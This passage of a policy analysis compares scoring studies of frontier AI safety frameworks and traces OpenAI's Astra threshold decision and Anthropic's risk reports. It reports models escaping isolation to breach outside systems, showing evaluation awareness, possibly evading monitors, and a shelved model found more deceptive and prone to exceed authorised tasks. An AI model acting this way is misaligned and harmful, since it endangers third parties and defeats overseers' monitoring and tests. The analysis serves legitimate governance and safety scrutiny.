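- Would the policy keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? Graders look at the evidence behind it (credibility) and at how well it allows for uncertainty (robustness).
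- Will the company follow it? This depends on how hard the commitments are to meet (feasibility), how likely the company is to comply, and whether the staff in charge have enough power.
- Can outsiders tell? Graders look at transparency and external scrutiny.

Graders could complete a survey, complete a survey and then attend a workshop after which they may revise their grades, or conduct an audit with access to confidential material. The paper grades no real policies, and its sample table of grades is made up. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that many of the seven criteria are hard to measure objectively, and that they weighted the criteria equally although they are unlikely to be equally important.

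The rubric sets a very high standard for credibility. According to the paper, the ideal policy might forbid training any frontier model until someone could formally verify that it was safe, which is stricter than anything in the pause letter. But the equal weights could reward a company for weakening its policy. A company that deletes a promise it was unlikely to keep would lose marks for credibility but might gain them for both feasibility and compliance. Anthropic's removal of its pause promise in 2026 could therefore raise its overall score.

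### Twelve policies and 65 criteria

The most detailed scoring study is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI. They first published it in December 2025 and have since revised it. They scored twelve policies on 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment, and governance. They did not consider anything else the companies had published, such as reports on individual models.

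Two researchers divided the first round of scoring by topic, and two others checked the results for consistency. A policy got 0% on a criterion it never mentioned and up to 100% on one it handled in an exemplary way, and "we may consider" earned less than "we will". The researchers published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so a reader who disagrees with a score can see what it was based on.

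Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33% and G42, an Emirati company, at 24%. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's policy. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

That last figure shows that most companies could do much better without inventing anything. One reason for caution is that 16 of the 65 best scores belong to companies outside the five leading developers. SaferAI's researchers note that those companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

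The weakest areas include several that the early warnings cared about.

- Unknown dangers. Nine companies scored 0%, and the other three at most 10%, on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. OpenAI's 2023 beta had a dedicated workstream for this, so here is a duty that the company dropped in 2025.
- Acceptable risk. No company stated what probability of severe harm it would accept. OpenAI got 10% for putting numbers on the harm without putting any on the probability.
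- Loss of control. The median score for measures against a misaligned model was 6%. OpenAI did best, with 30%, largely for describing what a good argument for safety would have to establish.
- Independent testing. All twelve scored 0% on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

The researchers checked whether a policy contains a commitment, but did not assess how well the company designed that commitment. A developer could set its capability thresholds far too high and still earn good marks for having them. The scores also cannot show whether a company follows its policy.

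Some of the scores are also out of date. The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 of Google's and the framework that Meta replaced in 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

xAI and Google revised their policies during the study, and the revisions lowered both companies' scores. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google changed its wording on updating a safety case after release from "will be updated" to "may be updated if deemed necessary".

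### How much a promise to stop is worth in points

SaferAI rewards firm wording, but it also gives points for so many other things that dropping one commitment barely changes a policy's score. Anthropic's 2025 policy still contained a commitment to pause, and SaferAI gave it 50% on the criterion about halting. That criterion belongs to the risk analysis group, where Anthropic scored 21%. Each group counts for a quarter of the total, so this one contributed only about 5 of Anthropic's 34 points. Without those 5 points, Anthropic would have scored roughly 29%, behind OpenAI and ahead of the ten other companies.

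Describing safeguards at length also helps a company's score. Amazon scored highest for protecting its models against theft, at 74%, after describing its security over nearly three pages, including the encryption standards. Such detail is useful because an auditor can check an encryption standard. But much of the description covers how Amazon protects its systems in general, and it leaves out what Amazon would do with a model too dangerous for those protections to be enough.

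The highest mark for halting was 50%, which went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. OpenAI and xAI got the same mark even though OpenAI's policy says it will "halt further development" at the Critical level and xAI's says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", wording the researchers called heavily hedged. Microsoft got 25% or less for an earlier version of its policy, but its current version makes the plainest promise to stop.

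METR's December 2025 comparison of common elements collects policy passages by subject without scoring them. From these passages, it counts six Seoul signatories with conditions for halting development. SaferAI concluded from largely the same texts that most companies lack clear, binding commitments to halt development. Both statements are defensible, because METR recorded whether a policy addresses halting and SaferAI judged how firmly it does so. SaferAI's conclusion is more relevant to whether a company would actually stop.

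### The AI Safety Index and its failing grades

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, has published four editions of its index. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew about, and each decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the experts disagreed.

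The table shows the five companies that both the index and SaferAI's study cover.

| Company | SaferAI's score | Policy SaferAI read | Index grade for safety frameworks | Index grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Version 2.2, May 2025 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | Version 2, April 2025 | C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 21% | The framework it replaced in 2026 | C- | F |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Version 3.0, September 2025 | C | D |
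| xAI | 16% | August 2025 version | D | F |

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute rank the policies in nearly the same order, but their rankings confirm each other less than independent rankings would. The Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence to grade safety frameworks, and only the grading was separate. The rankings differ only in the order of Meta and Google. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead because its policy described possible disasters more explicitly and Google's relied more on discretionary phrases.

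The panel gave Anthropic the top grade, a B-, even though the company had removed its unconditional promise to pause by June 2026. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the published comments also include praise for Anthropic's policy as the most detailed. An expert could reasonably conclude that a weakened policy is still the best available. But the grade means that the panel gave more weight to detail, reporting and named officers than to the loss of the promise to pause, which the people who gave the early warnings would have valued most.

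According to the institute, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not published safety frameworks but each still got a D- in that category rather than an F, partly because they have dedicated safety teams.

No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, and six of the nine failed. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that three of those six, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI, had already received some of the worst possible grades in the December 2025 edition. The grades mostly assess companies' work rather than the promises in their policies, since the four indicators are a published strategy, the monitoring of models used inside the company, technical safety research, and support for outside researchers. The reviewers found that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy" and owed their better grades to their research and their support for outside researchers. Meta failed even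 though reviewers welcomed its new engagement with the gravest risks.

One reviewer also objected to the methods the companies rely on, especially the study of a model's internal workings, because "detection is not prevention". Discovering that a model is planning to deceive its developer does not protect anyone by itself. But a monitor that can interrupt the model can prevent some harm, and detection gives the developer a reason to stop that it would not otherwise have.

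The institute campaigns as well as grading companies. Two of the index's 37 indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. One of the seven reviewers, David Krueger, initiated the extinction statement. None of this makes the grades wrong, and the index comes closer than the other studies to measuring companies against the early warnings. But a reader who finds those warnings unconvincing has little reason to accept its grades for existential safety.

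Some of the reviewers' public comments also claim more than the policies support. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Google's policy still bars an external release until the company has judged the remaining risk acceptable, and OpenAI's requires safeguards before it deploys a model with High capability. Each company makes these judgments itself, which is a serious weakness, but neither has announced a plan to release models it considers unsafe.

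No company seems to have published a reply to its grades in the index or to SaferAI's scores. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that five of the nine companies completed the institute's survey, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. OpenAI disclosed in its answers that outsiders had finished testing a model only after a period of broad use inside the company. No other company explained how its external tests relate to internal use.

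### Reading a policy for what it permits

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) used affordance analysis in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. The method began in psychology as a way of studying how objects make some actions easier and others harder. It classes a car that chimes until the driver fastens the seat belt as "requesting" that action, and a car that won't start until then as "demanding" it. An object can also "encourage", "discourage", "allow" or "refuse" an action, and its category may differ from one person to another.

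Researchers have recently begun to apply the method to policies. Coggins and colleagues coded a clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework which says that "OpenAI Leadership can also make decisions without the SAG's participation", where SAG stands for the Safety Advisory Group. They coded it as "allows" for the chief executive, because he may bypass the group, and as "refuses" for the group, because its members cannot block him. Coding the clause separately for each party shows this difference, which a reader could easily miss in a long document about careful procedures.

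They analyzed the clauses on the chief executive, the advisory group and the board this way, and compared the dangers OpenAI tracks with a list of 24 kinds of AI risk compiled at MIT. They concluded that the framework requests that OpenAI evaluate some risks in three of the 24 categories but demands no evaluations. They also found that it encourages the release of models with "medium" capabilities for severe harm and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones.

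The finding about the chief executive is well supported, because OpenAI's text gives him or his designee the final decision. The other findings are weaker, because the MIT list includes discrimination, environmental damage and the welfare of AI systems, which a policy on catastrophes was never meant to cover. Two entries on the list do relate to the early warnings. The researchers found only a request for research on AI that pursues its own goals against human ones, and only permission to investigate the loss of human agency.

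Because OpenAI dropped the "medium" label, they inferred that it encourages the release of such models, but "allows", a verb from their own vocabulary, would have been more accurate. They also state that the chief executive helps to lead the board's safety committee, citing an announcement from May 2024, but he left that committee in September 2024. They report no test of whether a second coder would have chosen the same verbs, which matters because the whole result depends on the difference between "requests" and "demands".

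The study's biggest problem is its reason for never coding anything as a demand on OpenAI. It codes the board's power to reverse the chief executive's decisions as a mere request, partly because the framework "is materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that reasoning no document, not even a statute, could demand anything. A text is binding if courts, boards or employees will enforce it. OpenAI's framework may guarantee very little, but not because it is a PDF. The method has a place for enforcement, since its users are supposed to ask whether an institution treats the object as legitimate, but the study only touches on it.

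### One committee, three readings

SaferAI's researchers and Coggins and colleagues assessed the same version of OpenAI's policy. SaferAI's researchers gave OpenAI 90% each for its advisory group and the board committee that oversees management, but Coggins and colleagues found that neither could be relied on to restrain the chief executive.

The disagreement is smaller than the scores make it look. SaferAI gave the two 90% scores for having an advisory body with defined tasks and a board committee with the power to intervene. On a separate criterion, whether anyone can push back against management, it gave OpenAI 50% and cited the clause that lets management decide without the advisory group. The Future of Life Institute's first recommendation to OpenAI is to remove management's power to override the group. All three agree that management makes the final decision, which the 90% scores alone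 don't show.

The studies disagree more sharply about the companies' promises to stop. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have made "firm pre-commitments to halt or withhold deployment" when safeguards are missing. Neither SaferAI's marks nor the affordance coding supports that description. OpenAI's instruction to halt at the Critical level is firm on its own, but the competitor clause and the chief executive's final say both weaken it. Mengesha's paper is conceptual and doesn't go through the policies clause by clause, so SaferAI's marks and the affordance coding are more reliable on this point.

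### Stories about AI risk

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) studies the language of the warnings themselves by comparing three manifestos. One is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity. The second, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, calls for faster technological growth. The third is by the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by Timnit Gebru, which concentrates on harm to marginalised communities. The paper examines the future each manifesto describes, who would gain or lose in that future, the manifesto's view of science and technology, and whether it presents people as having any choice about how AI develops.

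They argue that each story narrows the range of policies that seem possible. The first, for instance, leads to central control, with an international "off switch" for AI development. This is plausible, but they read only one text from each camp and no company policies, and they did not trace any phrase from a manifesto into a rule. Their question about choice would be worth applying to the policies. A company that writes a competitor clause, for example, assumes that rivals may press on with weak safeguards and considers only how it should respond, while the institute that proposes the off switch assumes that governments can stop everyone.

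### Whether nuclear power and aviation are fair comparisons

SaferAI's 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The researchers call this benchmark "aspirational" and accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. They still argue for using it because the public may expect the same level of assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries. That expectation seems fair, since the heads of three of these companies have compared the danger to nuclear war.

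The main objection is that AI developers lack the data. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a reactor will fail because they have decades of records on pumps, valves and near misses. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, so a developer that had to state the probability of one might make up a number. Cohere gave a related argument for leaving self-replication out of its policy, saying that studies of it were methodologically immature.

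SaferAI's results partly support the objection. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve companies would score only 39% in risk analysis, which includes setting a tolerable level of risk, but 75% in governance. The researchers suggest that good risk analysis methods may not exist yet, while good governance methods exist but few companies use them.

The objection doesn't excuse much of the shortfall in governance, because a company can appoint a senior risk officer or an internal auditor without solving any scientific problem. Yet the median score for having a senior risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit.

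One could also object that the borrowed standards are too lenient. Those industries became safe partly by learning from accidents, and SaferAI's researchers point out that some AI accidents might be irreversible. The treacherous turn adds a difficulty that aviation has never faced, since an aircraft wing performs the same whether or not it is being inspected. A policy could include every practice of a good airline and still rely too heavily on tests that a capable model had learned to pass.

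### When prevention fails

Scoring one policy at a time also leaves out what the companies would have to do together. Mengesha borrows from nuclear safety and pandemic planning as well, but looks at what happens once prevention has failed. In one of his examples, a model copies itself out of its developer's servers and then proves unable to improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. The developer, the cloud companies whose machines it might be running on, rival laboratories and several governments would all have to act, and might be discussing it with one another for the first time.

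The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, so that everyone starts from the same facts. Mengesha finds no equivalent in the company policies and thinks the reason is economic. A company that prepares for a shared emergency pays the full cost, while everyone benefits. Uncertainty makes this problem worse. In experiments where players must jointly pay to avoid a disaster, cooperation collapses when nobody knows exactly where the threshold for disaster lies, even among players who want to cooperate.

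He sees competitor clauses as a missed opportunity. In its old clause, Anthropic announced in advance how it might react to a rival's behaviour. Coordination requires that kind of openness, but the reaction Anthropic described was to relax its own safeguards.

His remedy is a public registry of emergency scenarios. Laboratories, cloud providers and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Reviewers would look for gaps and conflicting plans. Companies might also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act as promised. The proposal is untested, and it would need a public authority to run the registry. Neither the European Act nor the three state laws give anyone that job.

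## What OpenAI did when a model reached its highest threshold

Scoring a policy's wording cannot show whether the company will follow the policy when doing so is expensive. OpenAI provided some of the first evidence in August 2026, when it found that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified safeguards to match. It paused parts of the work, continued others, and released Astra less than four weeks later.

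### From 7 August to 3 September

Earlier in the summer, OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to target that company. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the breach only a week later. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI was still responding to the breach when the Astra results came in, so it is hard to tell which delays were caused by the breach and which by the results.

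| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What its framework required |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, and paused Astra work that fell short of new security requirements | Extra safeguards during development for any model forecast to reach Critical |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold and smaller runs continuing | The same |
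| 28 August | Restarted the large run | The same |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | A halt, unless OpenAI had already specified a Critical standard, and sufficient safeguards during development |
| 3 September | Released Astra widely, but restricted its strongest hacking functions | Sufficient safeguards, and a public account of them |

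OpenAI first announced its conclusion on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which says the company had reached it the night before. The framework requires public reports only for major releases, so OpenAI could have said nothing for weeks. It also voluntarily told the Trump administration that it planned to delay the release, a White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

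By 18 August OpenAI had extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Before the Hugging Face breach, its monitors had not covered all the training and testing in which models used tools. The new system alerts the safety, security and research teams to any likely violation of an important security boundary. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity.

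On 3 September OpenAI released a public version of Astra that refuses most offensive hacking work. Vetted defenders can apply for fuller access through the Daybreak Blue programme, which OpenAI planned to open first to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the public version completed 2.4% of test tasks that involved writing a working demonstration of an attack, while the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. The safety of the release therefore depends heavily on whom OpenAI admits to the programme.

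### What "halt further development" meant in practice

The instruction to halt applies to models that have reached Critical. OpenAI did not say that Astra had done so until 1 September, four days after its large training run had resumed. On a literal reading, the duty to halt began that day, when OpenAI also announced that its safeguards were good enough. If OpenAI had specified a Critical standard by then, the required halt ended immediately; otherwise, OpenAI was breaking its own rule.

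A more generous reading is that the halt began on 7 August, when OpenAI started treating Astra as possibly Critical. Journalists mostly read it this way. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at this threshold, and Axios described the slowdown as something the framework required. But if so, the halt was partial. OpenAI paused only the work that failed its new security requirements, until staff could make it comply. On 18 August it was still training at a smaller scale, partly to collect evidence about how its models behaved.

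This is not what most people would understand by "halt", but it is a sensible way to run a laboratory with a security problem, because OpenAI can hardly test whether its safeguards hold without running the model. It also fits quite well with the framework's other requirement to have sufficient safeguards in place while a Critical model is under development.

The two-week pause, which got most of the attention, may owe little to the framework. A company whose agents had just broken into another firm would probably have paused something even without a safety policy. On 1 September OpenAI wrote that it had paused certain training after the Hugging Face incident to harden its systems, and a spokesperson told Fortune that "everything was paused after Hugging Face". Two weeks earlier the company had told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".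 Both statements could be true, since the earlier one was about the safeguards rather than the pause.

OpenAI clearly tied a narrower set of measures to the Critical threshold: the stricter security requirements of 7 August, the pause on Astra work that did not meet them, and the extra monitoring.

OpenAI also held back larger training runs for more than two weeks. These runs were for future versions of Astra, so holding them back delayed those versions but did not directly delay the model that customers received in September. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure.

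### Whether a Critical standard existed before work resumed

The 2025 framework contained no Critical standard, so OpenAI had to write one before it could end a halt. By 18 August it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements for research. It restarted the large run once new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI could argue that these requirements were the Critical standard.

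OpenAI did not publish them under that name, before or after the restart. Its August posts describe kinds of protection, such as isolating risky work so that a single breach does not provide a path to the internet, but they do not explain how well a protection must work to count as adequate for a Critical model. The system card is more detailed, but its sections on internal use and on the framework also list measures without stating the standard they had to meet.

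OpenAI says its published account of the safeguards summarises an internal report, which contains details that could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold how the defences work, but a weaker one to withhold the standard they must meet. An attacker would learn little from a rule that, for example, a skilled team must fail to break the filters in a month of trying.

The framework requires OpenAI to have "specified" a Critical standard, but not to publish it. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the public record whether OpenAI followed the rule, a problem that stems as much from the rule's wording as from OpenAI's conduct.

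OpenAI had some warning that the framework would need its promised update. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High in hacking, six months before it had to consider the next level. The framework also calls for a review at least once a year.

OpenAI may be doing better in biology, where Astra is rated High but not Critical. It is already developing four scenarios of how an expert might misuse a model rated Critical. It also held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists on which abilities to test and which safeguards to consider.

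### The evidence that the safeguards were sufficient

A model is Critical in hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. To test this, OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version of the browser that lacked some protections, and 12 hours later it broke into the official release. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours.

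An outside laboratory, Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the lab's 226 hardest-to-fake challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used that finding to argue that Astra was only High. That it chose the stricter label, despite the trouble this brought, is probably the best evidence that it applied the threshold in good faith.

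The evidence on safeguards covers two dangers, a malicious user and a misaligned model. In a test of malicious use, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking requests written to get around its training, compared with 59% for Sol. Filters outside the model add protection. Four private companies tried to defeat the whole system and found no method serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new ways to get help with writing attacks, and it then worked to block them.

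To test for misalignment, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Another test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, gave each model very hard hacking problems and the chance to try breaking into surrounding systems instead of solving the problems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break in in 56% of cases, while Astra did so in none.

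These are large improvements, but Bostrom's treacherous turn is a reason for caution, especially if a model can tell it is being tested. OpenAI compared its models on a shared set of the replayed tasks and found that Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 8.8% of cases, compared with 2.6% for Sol. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of these limits, noting that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

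Monitoring is supposed to catch what the alignment tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, acknowledged that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute did not test whether Astra does so, and could not complete its tests of the model as an agent. The monitor also runs alongside the model, so harm can occur before the monitor intervenes.

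"Sufficient" was a judgement about imperfect evidence, though none of this shows that the release was a mistake. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decided, as the framework provides.

### Did the rule work or did it bend?

OpenAI argues that the framework served its purpose. On 7 August, it wrote that the framework had "already guided us through other capability transitions", citing the approach of the High threshold in biology in 2025, and said it was applying the same principle to Astra. Press coverage gives this view some support. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over hacking, and Fortune called it the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run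 on hold until late August, during an intense commercial race, and did not announce any use of its competitor clause.

The opposite reading is that OpenAI was able to bend the rule because it decided for itself what was sufficient. Stein-Perlman, Coggins and colleagues, and the Future of Life Institute had all made versions of that argument before August, criticising the framework's vague standards or management's final say. The Astra case fits their description closely, since OpenAI wrote the requirements, ran most of the tests, assessed the results and made the decision. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) made a different criticism, treating the planned rewrite as an admission that the rulebook was out of date.

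Both readings are partly right, because they concern different decisions. The framework seems to have had a real influence on OpenAI's decision to slow down. Its definition of Critical predated Astra by more than a year, and once OpenAI had said publicly that the model might meet it, doing nothing would have been embarrassing. The framework had much less influence on the decision to start again. Nothing in its text would have prevented OpenAI's leadership from declaring the new requirements adequate on 14 August instead of two weeks later.

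The precedent could matter more for AI that improves itself. OpenAI's instruction to halt is almost identical for that risk, where Astra is still below even the High level. Continuing small experiments in a sealed environment makes sense when a model is dangerous because it can hack. But if the danger is that a model can do AI research, small experiments inside the laboratory may increase it. A partial halt would then be much closer to no halt. The early warnings were more concerned with self-improving AI than with hacking.

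### The computing power and staff behind the promises

In July 2023, five months before the first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI made a promise that should have been easier to check. It said that over four years it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had already secured to working out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike would lead a new Superalignment team to do this work.

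Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, moving its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team never came close to receiving a fifth.

The pledge covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, which must be a small part of what the company has now, and it set no amount for any single year. OpenAI may well use more than that on alignment today, but it does not seem to have published figures that would settle the question, and the team that was supposed to use the computing power no longer exists. It is fairest to count the pledge as dropped. The 20% figure for monitoring that OpenAI reported in August 2026 does not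 revive it, because that figure is a share of the computing being monitored, and the computing power goes to watching current models instead of research on future ones.

A similar dispute arose shortly before the Astra decision over whether OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team. The *Financial Times* reported that it had, which OpenAI denies. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, partly because a company can reassign a team's people and duties without changing its name, or drop the name and keep the rest.

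Whoever is right, OpenAI did not break its written rules, because the 2025 framework no longer assigns the Preparedness team any duties by name. The Astra system card attributes the release decision to the advisory group and leadership, both of which would exist without the team. The public cannot see how many people now prepare the evidence those two bodies rely on, or whether any of them has the standing to object.

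### A shelved model and outside assessors

On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Journal*, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

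This is stronger evidence of restraint than the August pause, because OpenAI abandoned a planned release without a break-in forcing it to. The reason is also closer to the early warnings, since the problem was the model's own behavior rather than what a criminal might do with it. But the decision had little to do with any published threshold. The framework requires safeguards for a misaligned model but sets no pass mark for alignment tests. OpenAI applied a standard of its own, and it could apply a lower one to the next model without changing its policy.

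Outsiders might notice if it did, because the four organisations in the embedded assessment pilot that OpenAI announced in mid-November can publish their findings independently. However, each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The arrangement came too late for Astra. Outsiders had tested that model's abilities and tried to break its filters, but the system card's account of internal development mentions no outside review of the decision to resume training. OpenAI's 2023 framework had included an example in which an auditor confirmed that the safeguards worked before a model reached Critical. Embedded assessors could do this for the next such model if their agreed scope includes the standard that OpenAI uses and the decision to resume training.

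## What Anthropic, Google and others did as thresholds came near

Anthropic has come close to its thresholds at least as often as OpenAI has, and it has published more about what happened. Google has issued two early warnings that a model was nearing one of its thresholds. xAI and Meta had the easier task of publishing a policy by February 2025 and then following it.

### Anthropic's first year

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed four shortfalls from its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy. It had finished tests late, left out basic techniques, and not designed some tests for the promised safety margin. It had also replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with ones it thought better, without updating the policy.

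The weak tests matter most, because a company that fails to draw out a model's full abilities may not know how close the model is to a threshold. None of these lapses looks dangerous for the models of 2024, though. Anthropic reported all four itself, so outsiders cannot tell whether the list is complete.

### The first safeguards that cost something

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 and applied ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. Its policy required the safeguards in that case, even though Anthropic had not established that the model could do this.

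The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. They cost money to run and sometimes block legitimate work. A research version that Anthropic had tested a few months earlier added 23.7% to the computing power needed to answer users. Anthropic accepted drawbacks of this kind because it was unsure whether the safeguard was needed, which is how the policy was supposed to work.

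Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, complained that Anthropic had weakened its security standard at the last minute. Anthropic said it made the change because insider theft adds little to the danger from weapons, but that doesn't explain the timing. The company has not said whether it would have met the older standard.

The classifiers also had a large gap from May 2025 to April 2026, when they did not run on some contractor traffic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* puts the number of contractors at roughly 50,000 and explains that their traffic was flagged for internal use. The policy did allow lighter protection for internal use and trusted users, but 50,000 people working through outside vendors is a large group to trust. Anthropic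 disclosed the gap itself, and worried mainly that it might have made other similar mistakes.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the research threshold

A model that crossed the next threshold, AI R&D-4 for entry-level research, would need an affirmative case on misalignment, and Anthropic began to practise making such cases before one was required.

- October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk of misaligned actions that contribute to catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible".
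- November 2025. On releasing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised a similar report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable.
- 10 February 2026. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4.6 below the threshold, though it found this "becoming increasingly difficult" to establish, and published its *Sabotage Risk Report* for the model.
- 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of the policy took effect, without the threshold or the duty attached to it.

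Anthropic justified the rewrite by arguing that it would be dangerous to stop alone while careless rivals carried on, though it acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

Declaring the threshold crossed in February would have meant little extra work for Anthropic, even though the timing looks bad. The old policy would have required ASL-3 security, which was already in place, and an affirmative case, most of which Anthropic had just written. Anthropic continued this work after rewriting the policy, though it was no longer required to.

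Anthropic published its first Risk Report alongside the new policy and rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, a week after OpenAI first announced its concerns about Astra. The report covers the models Anthropic was using on 15 July. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. It also rated the risk from automated research as low, with less confidence than before, and the risk from chemical and biological weapons as low but not negligible.

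Anthropic raised the misalignment rating because of recent hacking incidents. In tests by an outside partner, Claude models were supposed to be in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic found three such incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It admitted in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had missed a fourth, which it found only while collecting transcripts to share with METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

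The report also revealed an unreleased system called Model 2, somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's strongest released model. Staff used both heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from misuse but does much less to reduce the risk from misalignment, since Anthropic expects dangerous sabotage to become possible first inside AI companies.

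#### How the misalignment argument works

Anthropic sorts misalignment into three kinds: the kind it knows about, unknown misalignment that shows up across many situations ("pervasive"), and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones ("context-dependent"). The total risk is then a sum over the three:

risk = Σ (probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop)

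Anthropic expresses its risk estimates in words that could mean very different probabilities. For example, it considers severe pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and thinks its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to stop a resulting catastrophe. To use hypothetical figures, if "very unlikely" means 1% and the safeguards work half the time, the chance of catastrophe from that source is 0.5%. If it means 0.01%, the chance is a hundred times smaller. Mowshowitz similarly complained that nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium", and he was inclined to call the overall risk medium.

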